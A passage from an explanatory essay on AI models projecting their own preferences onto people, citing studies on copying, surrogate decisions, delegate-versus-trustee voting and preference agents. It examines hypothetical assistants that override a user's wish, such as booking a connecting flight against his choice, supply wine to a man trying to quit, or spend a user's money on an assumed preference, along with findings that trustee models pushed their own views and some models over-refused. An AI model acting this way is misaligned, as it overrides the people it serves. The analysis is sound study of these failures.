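Copying reverses the direction of projection. The model adopts a preference it has learned that people hold, so its own choices come to resemble its picture of what people want.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports four studies of copying in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The first used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt said that people would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples with larger sums. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. In half the sessions, the two currencies were swapped.

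Both models favoured whichever currency people were said to like. They followed people's taste in 37.5% of sessions when the sure amount was 10, worth as much as the lottery, and in 17% when it was only 5. This may be reasonable, since people might have had a good reason to prefer one currency.

The models had no such justification in the next study, where the prompt told them that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take 12 over 11 when the currencies are worth the same, so the choice doesn't show which currency people like. The models still copied this preference about as much as before. GPT-4o's written answers showed that it had inferred a liking for Tenits in every session.

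Projection can't explain this mistake about what people want, because GPT-4o had no earlier preference for the made-up currency and made the same mistake when the names were swapped. It seems to have taken people's choice of something as proof that they liked it.

The third study described a made-up experiment on lotteries with a 50% chance of winning $6 and a 50% chance of losing some other sum. In one version, the participants were loss averse, meaning they gave losses more weight than equal gains, and in the other they were keen to gamble. Judging by its own choices, GPT-4o gave losses about 1.2 times the weight of gains after the loss-averse version and 1.07 times after the other. For Qwen, the figures were about 1.74 and 0.93. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference.

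In the last study, the models read the abstract of one of three real papers on loss aversion, or no paper. One paper reported that people give losses 1.96 times the weight of gains, and another put the figure at 1.07. GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains after the first paper, 1.04 times after the second and 1.09 times with no paper. Qwen's figure changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. The models copied loss aversion even though the research presented it as a bias. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, which they may have taken as an instruction to choose as the people in the paper did.

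Copying could confound a comparison across models. If one model had read mostly about cautious people and another mostly about gamblers, each might choose as those people did and expect everyone else to do the same. Training can separate copying from projection. If a model projects, training it to choose differently should also change its forecast of what people will choose. If it copies, that training should not affect its forecast, but changing what it reads about people should change its own choices. It would not be surprising if a model did both, since the same weights produce its choices and its forecasts.

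### Which findings pass

None of the published findings on language models passes all three tests, and most can't pass any because the researchers didn't measure both the model's choices and its forecasts. This group includes the digital twins' errors and GPT-4's overestimates of giving in the dictator game. The table covers the findings that come closest to passing.

| Finding | Do forecasts follow own choices when the truth is fixed? | Do they move when the disposition changes? | Does the link weaken for unlike groups? |
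|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues on gambles | Perhaps, but in few models | Not tested | Hinted at by the monkey comparison |
| Choi and colleagues on false consensus | Usually, but the prompt assigned the choice | Not tested | Not tested |
| Betley and colleagues on leisure activities | No forecasts of people | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shapira and colleagues on games | Own choices not recorded | Forecasts moved, along with much else | Not tested |
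| Negotiations with an observer | Yes, in one model | Yes, but the prompt supplied the priorities | Not tested |

Liu and colleagues have the best evidence about models' own habits, since they recorded both the models' choices and their forecasts of people's choices. Both became more rational when the models used a chain of thought and in more capable models. With a chain of thought, the correlation between Llama 3 8B's forecasts and expected value was only 0.57, far below GPT-4o's. Projection would make choices and forecasts change together in this way, but so would better arithmetic.

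Choi and colleagues assigned the models' choices in the prompts for their main experiment. They came closer to a real test when they let the models choose freely, and they report in a footnote that the effect also appeared there, in the cases where the choices were mixed.

The negotiation study comes closest to passing, but it is unclear whether a preference learned in training would have the same effect as a table of points in a prompt.

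Researchers already have most of what they need to test for projection. The training that made Gemma seek risk could also produce a cautious version, and Shapira and colleagues used 1,001 lottery problems for which people's choices are on record. Researchers could ask both versions to predict those choices, along with a third version trained for equally long on something unrelated. If the risk-seeking version predicted much more gambling than the cautious one did, and the third version's predictions barely changed, edited text and a pull towards the average could not explain the difference.

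## What harmful conclusions can projection lead to?

An AI that assumes people are like itself can provide something a person is trying to give up, override a wish it doesn't share, or act on instructions nobody gave. It can also draw mistaken moral conclusions. In tests, language models have made some of the inferences behind these harms. The best evidence that projection leads to wrong choices for others comes from studies of people making decisions for sick relatives.

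### Reading weakness as desire

Suppose a man who is trying to drink less lets an AI assistant manage his groceries. He plans the week's order on Sunday and leaves out wine, but on most Thursday evenings he adds two bottles. Like the smoker's observer, the assistant assumes that people buy what they want. It concludes that he keeps forgetting the wine on Sundays and starts adding it for him. He drinks it because it is there, and the assistant counts the lack of complaints as success.

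Simulations have shown the first step, in which an observer mistakes a bias for a preference. The assistant's evidence is also realistic. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), which reviews research on AI shopping agents, notes that these agents can't see what users really want and rely on stand-ins such as prompts, past behaviour and demographic data. The remaining steps, from the inference to the delivery and the drinking, are an argument rather than a finding.

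An impatient model might be especially likely to make this mistake. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used in place of survey respondents, were less patient than people when choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. GPT-3.5 prioritized the earlier date, so the amounts rarely mattered. A model that expected people to be this impatient would see nothing odd in the Thursday orders. But both models were more patient in German and Mandarin, so their impatience may not have been stable enough to project onto people. Newer models have since replaced them.

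### Overruling a wish the AI doesn't share

Suppose the man flying home for his mother's birthday had asked for the direct flight. The assistant decides that he is exaggerating a small risk and books the cheaper connecting route, reasoning that he would want it if he thought clearly. This is paternalistic because the assistant has treated the difference between his choice and its own as proof that he made a mistake.

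An AI can't avoid this simply by trusting every choice, because then it would keep delivering the wine, even though the drinker rejects his Thursday choice every Sunday. The traveller, by contrast, has given no sign that he regrets wanting a direct flight. The only evidence against his choice is that the assistant would have chosen differently.

Political theorists draw a similar distinction between delegates, who vote as the people they represent would, and trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in those people's interests. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave both roles to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The voters were 100 fictional Americans whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As a delegate, a model predicted whether each voter would say yes or no to a policy. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each vote would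 be for that person at different times, and a formula combined the scores. In the simpler version, the total for each vote was

w · (short-term score) + (1 − w) · (long-term score),

where w is the weight on the short term. Suppose a model gives a yes vote 40 for the short term and 80 for the long term, and a no vote 60 and 50. The trustee votes no if w is above 0.6 and yes if it is below. The voter supplies neither of the long-term scores, so the model's own opinion can enter there.

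The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. On policies that divide experts, such as immigration and pensions, the delegates' votes matched the model's own view 57–65% of the time, depending on the model. When the models acted as trustees and gave most weight to the long term, agreement rose to 72–83%, and support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for voters who most disagreed with the models.

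| Fictional voters | Delegate's votes that matched the model's view | Trustee's votes that matched the model's view |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The models correctly predicted that Republicans would vote differently from them, but often judged that Republicans would be better off voting the way the models would. We would expect this from a paternalist that projects its values, but also from a trustee with good reasons for its opinions, since a policy can benefit someone who opposes it.

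Fulay and colleagues tried to separate good judgement from bias by adding five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation. The trustees mostly moved towards the experts' views, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models already agreed with the experts on all five topics, so a trustee that merely substituted its own opinion would have produced the same improvement as one that had worked out each voter's interests. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could tell whether the trustees had served them well.

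### Acting on instructions nobody gave

People often tell an assistant to choose whatever they would prefer. What the assistant is allowed to do then depends on what the user wants, so an AI that is wrongly certain about the user's preference will also be wrongly certain about what it may do.

Suppose a woman tells a booking agent that she ranks a pool above breakfast, breakfast above a gym, and a gym above parking. One hotel has a pool and a gym, and another has breakfast and parking. By her ranking, the first is better, because the pool beats breakfast and the gym beats parking. But her ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer a hotel with only a pool or one with the other three features, so the agent should ask her.

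*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B on questions with a definite answer and on matching questions that the given preferences didn't settle. On the unsettled questions, a response counted as correct only if it said that the preferences didn't determine an answer. The models did far worse on these, and in several settings they got almost none right. Also accepting responses that named the assumption behind their answer barely changed the scores.

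In choices like the one between the hotels, all four models nearly always picked the bundle containing the single best item, even when the alternative had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that they were assuming anything. This may be projection, but the researchers didn't check whether the models would choose that way for themselves. The models could also be following a rule they learned from textbooks.

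The models were also sometimes too cautious. When the preferences came as a set of separate comparisons, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often answered that two items couldn't be compared, even though a chain of comparisons connected them. Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice answer helped Gemini identify when information was missing, but it led Claude to pick that answer even when the question had a definite one.

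The study tested what models conclude, but not what they do next. We can infer from the results that an agent might book the hotel with the pool, spending the woman's money based on a ranking she never gave.

### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative, called a surrogate, to decide. In the United States, surrogates must follow "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) reports that more than 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and that only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

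Surrogates predict patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time, according to a review of 16 studies described in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who answered questions about imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke.

Many of the mistakes surrogates make look like projection. Fagerlin et al. (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, studied 60 students paired with a parent and 361 elderly outpatients paired with their chosen surrogates. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to those of the person they were predicting for. But projecting led to correct predictions more often than assuming the opposite of one's own wishes did.

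Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, surveyed 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties. Each partner imagined having a serious illness with very little chance of survival and said whether they would want to continue or stop treatment. One partner also predicted the other's answer. The table's first row shows how often these predictions were right. The other rows, calculated from the survey's figures, show how well two simple rules would have done.

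| Method of prediction | Severe, constant pain | Limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people |
|---|---|---|
| What people predicted | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| Always giving one's own answer | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Always answering "stop" | 79.9% | 92.5% |

After decades of marriage, people predicted their spouses' answers little better than if they had given their own. They would have done better still by answering "stop" every time. But that rule is wrong for every spouse who wants to continue, one in five in the case of severe pain, and following it could lead to their deaths.

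Half the spouses had discussed their wishes beforehand with the partner who made the prediction. Those partners were no more accurate than the others and relied on their own preferences just as much. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, adds that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, studied surrogates who had wrongly predicted what seriously ill hospital patients wanted. Of the 144 who were wrong about resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. Of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend life or relieve pain, 88.4% had done so. Each question had only two possible answers, so about half the predictions would match the surrogates' own wishes by chance if those wishes were evenly split and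 unrelated to the predictions. The second figure is therefore much stronger evidence of projection.

A surrogate can also predict one choice and make another, a problem that better predictions would not correct. Batteux and colleagues asked 153 people in Britain what chance of success a burdensome treatment would need for them to accept it. On average, people expected their partner to answer much as they did. But when deciding on the partner's behalf, they accepted a chance of success about five percentage points lower than they thought the partner would. In earlier interviews, some surrogates had said they found it hard to set aside their wish not to lose the person.

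An algorithm might predict which treatment a patient would want better than a relative could. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about treatment and using traits such as age, education and religion to estimate a patient's preferences. In a first test with machine learning, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation. The best of three versions of the algorithm was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the people's partners.

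A program like this has no wishes about resuscitation to project. But it describes people who resemble the patient, and critics object that a decision should reflect the patient's own values. Others have therefore proposed a personalised predictor, a language model further trained on the patient's own writing, such as social media posts. This could bring projection back, because few people post about ventilators, and when the patient has written nothing relevant, the model has to base its answer on something else. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (P4 is the abbreviation for these predictors) rejects the proposal, while *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends it.

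Tests of whether language models can learn one person's wishes from examples have had mixed results. Cheng et al., in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% after five sample answers to 64% after ten, then levelled off. An abstract from some of the same researchers, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, describes a similar test on 50 synthetic patients, built from real people's choices about cancer care. But in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, language models predicted a person's moral choices barely better after seeing that person's earlier decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples got 82% right when people had to choose and 76% when they could also be undecided, so the examples contained enough information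 about the person, but the language models failed to use it.

Relatives may not want to give up the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a common theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine what happens.

### Mistaken moral conclusions

An AI could also project when it works out what people approve of or what matters morally. Earlier arguments imply that the three inferences below are possible, but the tests of language models provide only indirect evidence about them.

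Many people who say they care about hens buy the cheapest eggs. An AI might give their purchases more weight than their words, because eggs cost money and these shoppers have chosen the cheap ones hundreds of times with the labels in front of them. It could then conclude that they endorse keeping hens in cages. The argument has some merit, since what people will pay for is often good evidence of what they want.

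People can buy eggs from caged hens without approving of the cages, so an AI can't infer approval from the purchase. Suppose a woman would pay £200 a year to see ten million hens freed. Buying cage-free eggs would cost her an extra £50 a year and free one hen, which is worth £0.00002 to her, so she buys the cheap eggs. She would still vote for a national ban on cages that raised her costs by the same £50, because it would free all ten million hens. Her choices are consistent and rational. Other shoppers may never have thought about the hens at all, and an AI that considers every fact on a label could easily miss that. Even if people did approve of cages, their approval wouldn't establish how anyone ought to treat hens.

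An AI that objects to cages could make the opposite mistake and assume that everyone would agree with it on reflection. One policy in the delegate and trustee experiment said that people should eat less meat to help the environment. Models acting as delegates voted in line with their own view 54–69% of the time, and those acting as trustees did so 82–100% of the time. The policy wasn't about animal suffering, but the models again moved towards their own opinion when judging what was good for voters.

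An AI might also wrongly conclude that people respond only to incentives. It could argue that rewards in training shaped everything it does, and that evolution and upbringing shaped people in much the same way. Wages and fines do change what people do, and even a volunteer gets some satisfaction from helping. But people have other motives too. Even if parental love exists because it helped our ancestors' children survive, a parent still wants the child to be well. And if satisfaction counts as an incentive, the theory fits anything a person might do, so it can't predict whether paying volunteers would bring in more of them. An AI that ran a blood bank on this theory might stop appealing to donors' sense of duty and lose the ones who came for that reason.

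The dictator games described earlier contradict the narrower claim that people give only when they get something back. GPT-4 made the opposite error by overestimating how much people would give in those games.

Finally, an AI that feels no pain might give too little weight to suffering. It could defend this as caution because it can't observe pain directly and reports of pain may be inaccurate. Some discount for uncertainty is reasonable. If a procedure has a 90% chance of causing pain as bad as losing £1,000, the AI should treat the risk as equivalent to losing £900. But it would be wrong to lower that figure further because it feels no pain itself, which is no evidence about how much a patient's pain matters. The AI would have less to correct this mistake when dealing with a hen, which can't object as a patient can.

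People make a milder version of this mistake, called the empathy gap. Moorman and colleagues cite research suggesting that the gap persists even in people who have felt the same pain before.

### How the error can sustain itself

If an AI is wrong about what someone wants, the person's reaction will often reveal the mistake. But the person may instead come to accept the view the AI attributed to them.

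In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain build AI agents to represent their preferences about home energy. Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. In an interview, each person corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios, and refined it where the two differed. Afterwards, the people and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

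Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But in the new scenarios, agreement between agents and their owners ranged from complete to almost none. The agents resembled one another more than the people did, held stronger opinions, and never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. One scenario proposed slowing electric car charging when renewable power was low. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour. The owners worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents focused on benefits to the grid.

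Some people preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One interview participant thought that a discounted tariff for poorer households should require them to use power at certain times, to discourage them from watching television all day. The agent stressed how hard it might be for such households to shift their use. The participant accepted the point and said the agent had cleverly captured everything they would want.

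Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine". People saw their agent improve during the interview but never saw the later comparison, and they may have wanted the agent to work well because they had helped build it. None of them could see that other people's agents were biased in the same direction.

The study doesn't show that the agents were projecting, because Fell didn't measure GPT-5's own preferences. It had only 12 participants and one model, so it also can't show how common overtrust is. Changing one's mind isn't always harmful. After reading his agent's answer, one man who had opposed automatic control of his appliances realised that he only objected to someone else controlling them. Few people have firm views on energy tariffs, so an agent may help them work out what they think. But if an agent projects its own view and the user adopts it, asking the user whether the agent was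 right will no longer reveal the error.

An AI's mistake about what people want can also remove the options that would have revealed the mistake. Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that AI shopping agents concentrate demand on a few products, and that updating a model can substantially shift sellers' market shares. They don't test what happens to the products that agents neglect.

Suppose 100 people let AI agents book their flights on the same route, and 40 of them would pay £60 more to fly direct. The agents care mainly about average cost and assume that only ten would, so they book ten direct seats. The airline cancels the direct flight because it needs 30 passengers to keep it going. The next year, all 100 take the connecting flight. An agent that learns from past bookings will find that nobody flies direct, although 40 people would still pay £60 more to do so.

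## Would a more capable AI stop projecting, and what else reduces the error?

A more capable AI would probably project less wherever it can check its forecasts of what people do. But forecasting behaviour well wouldn't be enough to tell it what people want, and an AI that knew what people want might still not care about it.

Some people think a better predictor will notice its failed forecasts and correct them, and some add that greater understanding brings better morals. Others think even perfect predictions of behaviour would leave open what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would know what people want, but they fear that it wouldn't care.

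### When failed forecasts correct the error

Projection produces wrong forecasts, and a system that learns from its mistakes should make fewer of them. If an assistant expects 90% of travellers to take the connecting flight and only 60% do, it has a reason to change its view of travellers. After 1,000 bookings, its own preference should have almost no effect on its forecasts.

Language models have become much better at some forecasts of this kind. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared how well two models and 119 human experts forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts. GPT-5 also showed no curse of knowledge on the violin task, though some earlier models had failed it in other ways.

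An AI can correct a forecast only if it sees the forecast fail. The grocery assistant predicts that the man will drink the wine it adds to his order, and he drinks it. The booking agents predict that hardly anyone will fly direct, and nobody can after the airline cancels the route, so neither forecast appears wrong. The argument that an AI will correct its forecasts is strongest when people choose freely among the options and the AI sees the result. It is weaker when the AI's own actions shape what people choose, and weaker still when the AI is predicting whether people will be glad of what they chose.

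Some moral realists, who believe that there are facts about what is worth wanting, argue that a mind able to master physics would also discover that suffering is bad and act accordingly. Critics answer that reasoning can make goals more consistent without making them good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, so it is hard to say what he could learn that would change his mind. A realist can reply that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week doesn't matter.

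Even if the realists are right, good morals don't prevent projection. The robot that cared most about the cat was also the most willing to make sacrifices to open the wrong door. An AI that trusted its own moral judgement might also be quicker to overrule a person who disagreed with it.

### What perfect prediction leaves open

An AI that could predict every cigarette the smoker will light still couldn't tell from those predictions whether she wants to smoke or wants to stop and keeps failing. This is because different wants can produce the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

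A capable AI would have more evidence than cigarettes. It could read what she and her friends write to each other. But writing is behaviour too, so the proof still applies, and the AI has to assume something about how her words relate to her wants. It could learn from human writing which assumptions people usually make.

But better forecasts wouldn't make the AI use those assumptions. It might predict perfectly that the smoker's friends will say she wants to quit, and still act on its own theory that people want whatever they buy. It would have to treat the friends' judgement as evidence about what she wants, not just as something to predict.

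### Knowing without caring

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says people make mistakes in predicting how AI will behave when they assume that a machine must be like a human or like a lawnmower. The essay rejects the story in which an AI pursues its task until it wipes out humanity, never knowing that people wanted something else. According to the essay, a good enough predictor would know what its operators meant, and the worry is that it "won't care what we want."

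The essay also describes how the human brain evolved to predict other people by putting itself in their place, which works better when the two people are alike. Its example of this method failing is old magazine covers that show insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators apparently found the women attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would.

An AI may not need to imagine itself in someone's place to predict what they will choose. Before he lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov believed a machine couldn't see the long-term consequences of a weakened row of pawns. Deep Blue found the right moves anyway by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Similarly, an AI might predict what an exhausted nurse will choose without imagining itself exhausted.

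No current experiment can test a claim about superintelligence, but parts of the argument have some support. Albarracin and colleagues' agents predicted their partners well even when the agents weren't designed to care about them. Some models also track other people's beliefs better than their own ignorance, so they seem to use some method other than putting themselves in someone's place. But today's models often don't know what people want, and they already book flights and buy groceries.

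An early mistake about wants could also lead to the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Suppose developers train an assistant by rewarding it each time the drinker accepts a bottle of wine. A later, more capable version may work out that he was trying to quit drinking. But if training has taught it to value deliveries, learning this gives it no reason to stop making them.

### How models change as they improve

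In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Some were about beliefs, such as how likely something is, and others were about preferences. One pair of preference questions involved gambles. In the first, someone receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, someone receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both offer a choice between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second.

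Stronger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs and more humanlike answers to questions about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

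If these models projected, the stronger ones would overestimate how well people judge probabilities but would predict more accurately how people feel about gains and losses. However, Bini and colleagues asked only a few questions and recorded only the models' own answers. The newer reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested nearly always maximised the expected payoff, so the trend in preferences may also have reversed since.

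More reasoning doesn't simply make a model less human, either. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and models play a game with four buttons. Three show red half the time, and the fourth shows red 90% of the time. The player presses buttons for two to 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked in each round, and then guesses which is the odd one out. The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button looks most likely to be the odd one, and it wins 67.8% of games.

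Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61%, roughly the same share as the best models. The researchers distinguished between losses caused by pressing less useful buttons and losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from what the players saw. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of error took off the win rate.

| Player | Cost of pressing less useful buttons | Cost of wrong conclusions |
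|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Extended reasoning made the models more like people in several ways. They forgot less of what they had seen, acted more decisively on it, and were less likely to repeat their last press out of habit. But their weaknesses ended up nearly opposite to people's. A model that used itself as a guide to people would wrongly expect them to gather evidence badly and interpret it well, even with the same overall score as theirs.

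These results concern models' own behavior. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with gambles, stronger models also assumed that other people were more rational, so a model can get worse at predicting people as its own reasoning improves. Lippert and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they asked about groups, which are easier to predict than individuals.

### Why a model can be right about groups and wrong about people

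In July 2026, a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar published *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. The team collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In each experiment, different groups saw different material, such as rival versions of a message. GPT-4 simulated how a range of Americans would respond to each version, and the team compared the simulated differences between groups with the real ones.

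GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the experiments' actual results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work with slightly different data. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of many people. It also did well on experiments that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so it wasn't just remembering the answers.

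Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, human forecasters exaggerate effects too. GPT-4's forecasts were less accurate for a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to pooled experts' forecasts. Combining the model's forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

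Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published experiments with three models in place of people. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but the effects were larger than in people. Researchers often measure an effect relative to the spread of answers, so the effects may be larger partly because simulated people are too alike. In a test on 319 field experiments described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside the West.

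A model can do well on such tests and still project. Suppose a charity tries out two letters. The plain one persuades 30% of people to give, and the moving one persuades 36%. A model that would itself give 60% of the time after reading either letter predicts the average of its own rate and the true one, which is 45% for the plain letter and 48% for the moving one. These predictions are 15 and 12 points too high, but the model still correctly predicts that the moving letter works better. If it made the same mistake about 50 pairs of letters, each predicted effect would be half the real one, so the predicted and real effects would correlate perfectly.

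Averages are also easier to predict because individual differences largely cancel out. If people's answers on a five-point scale typically fall about one point from the average, the average of 600 people will typically fall within about 0.04 points of the population average. A forecaster can predict it without knowing anything about any of the 600. But a forecaster who knows only that exactly 36% of people will donate does best by predicting that each person won't, which is right for 64% of people and wrong for every donor.

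TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports on a recent study in which GPT-4 predicted the average answer to each question on personality questionnaires before 600 people had filled them in. Its predictions had correlations of 0.71 and 0.85 with the real averages for two questionnaires. Predicting these averages required information about which statements people tend to agree with, but not about how individuals differ in their answers.

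Peng and colleagues' digital twins had the harder task of predicting individuals, and their answers correlated with those of the people they modelled at only about 0.2. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on another study in which twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modelling. An assistant that books flights for one person needs to predict what that person wants, and progress on survey experiments is little evidence that it can.

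### Training on records of human choices

The most direct remedy is to train a model on what people choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. They called the resulting model Centaur.

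The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the answer people chose, calculated from the published scores. A higher figure means a better prediction.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before the training |
|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% |
| A familiar kind of task with a third option | 66% | 54% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% |

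In familiar experiments, Centaur also beat specialised psychological theories in all but one case. In one learning task, the choices it generated reproduced the variety of strategies people use, not just the average.

Training like this could reduce projection by giving the model better evidence about people and by making its own answers more human, so that using them as a guide does less harm. But a model that learns to choose as people do may also pick up their blind spots. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a study in which players had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time, much like the human players in the original study. The researchers count this as a success because they wanted a model of people, but it also suggests that Centaur learned to expect human behaviour even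 from an artificial agent.

Centaur's skill also has limits. In Guiomar and colleagues' button game, versions of Centaur did little better than chance and no better than comparable Llama models. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data. In the familiar experiments, size barely mattered, and models with about a billion weights could match Centaur. In 18 new experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 beat the best model without such training. More records of the same experiments would therefore add little. Training would need to cover a wider range of situations, and many of the choices an assistant makes for people don't resemble any psychology experiment.

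Critics had also suspected that such models mostly continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices without using the problem itself. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the details of each problem and its results with placeholders. This removed about 76% of the gain from training, so the models were using those details.

Even a perfect version of Centaur would only predict behaviour. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. An assistant that used Centaur's predictions to choose for the drinker or the smoker would repeat their mistakes.

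### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

In standard training on human feedback, the program assumes that every rater is equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let the assumed reliability vary from one comparison to the next. With two answers to choose from, the Boltzmann formula puts the probability that a rater prefers the first at

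1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers. A separate language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The program's predicted probability that a rater will prefer an answer worth two points more is 88% when β is 0.98 but only 51% when β is 0.02, so in the second case it learns almost nothing from the choice.

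The judge looks at both the question and the chosen answer. If a rater avoids the usual mistake on the puzzle about Linda the bank teller, the rater's answer counts in full.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a better answer and a biased one, and the researchers simulated raters who often preferred the biased one. Before any of this training, the model, Mistral 7B, gave the better answer 42.4% of the time.

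| Simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer | Better answers after training with a fixed β | Better answers after training with a varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The benefit depended on how well the judge detected each bias. The rate of better answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point higher for the four it detected less than 55% of the time. The ratings were simulated, and real raters' mistakes may be harder to recognise.

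The method could help with the smoker. If the judge marked her choices to smoke in the moment as probably biased but trusted her evening decisions about the next day, the program would learn mainly from the evening decisions and correctly give cigarettes a negative value.

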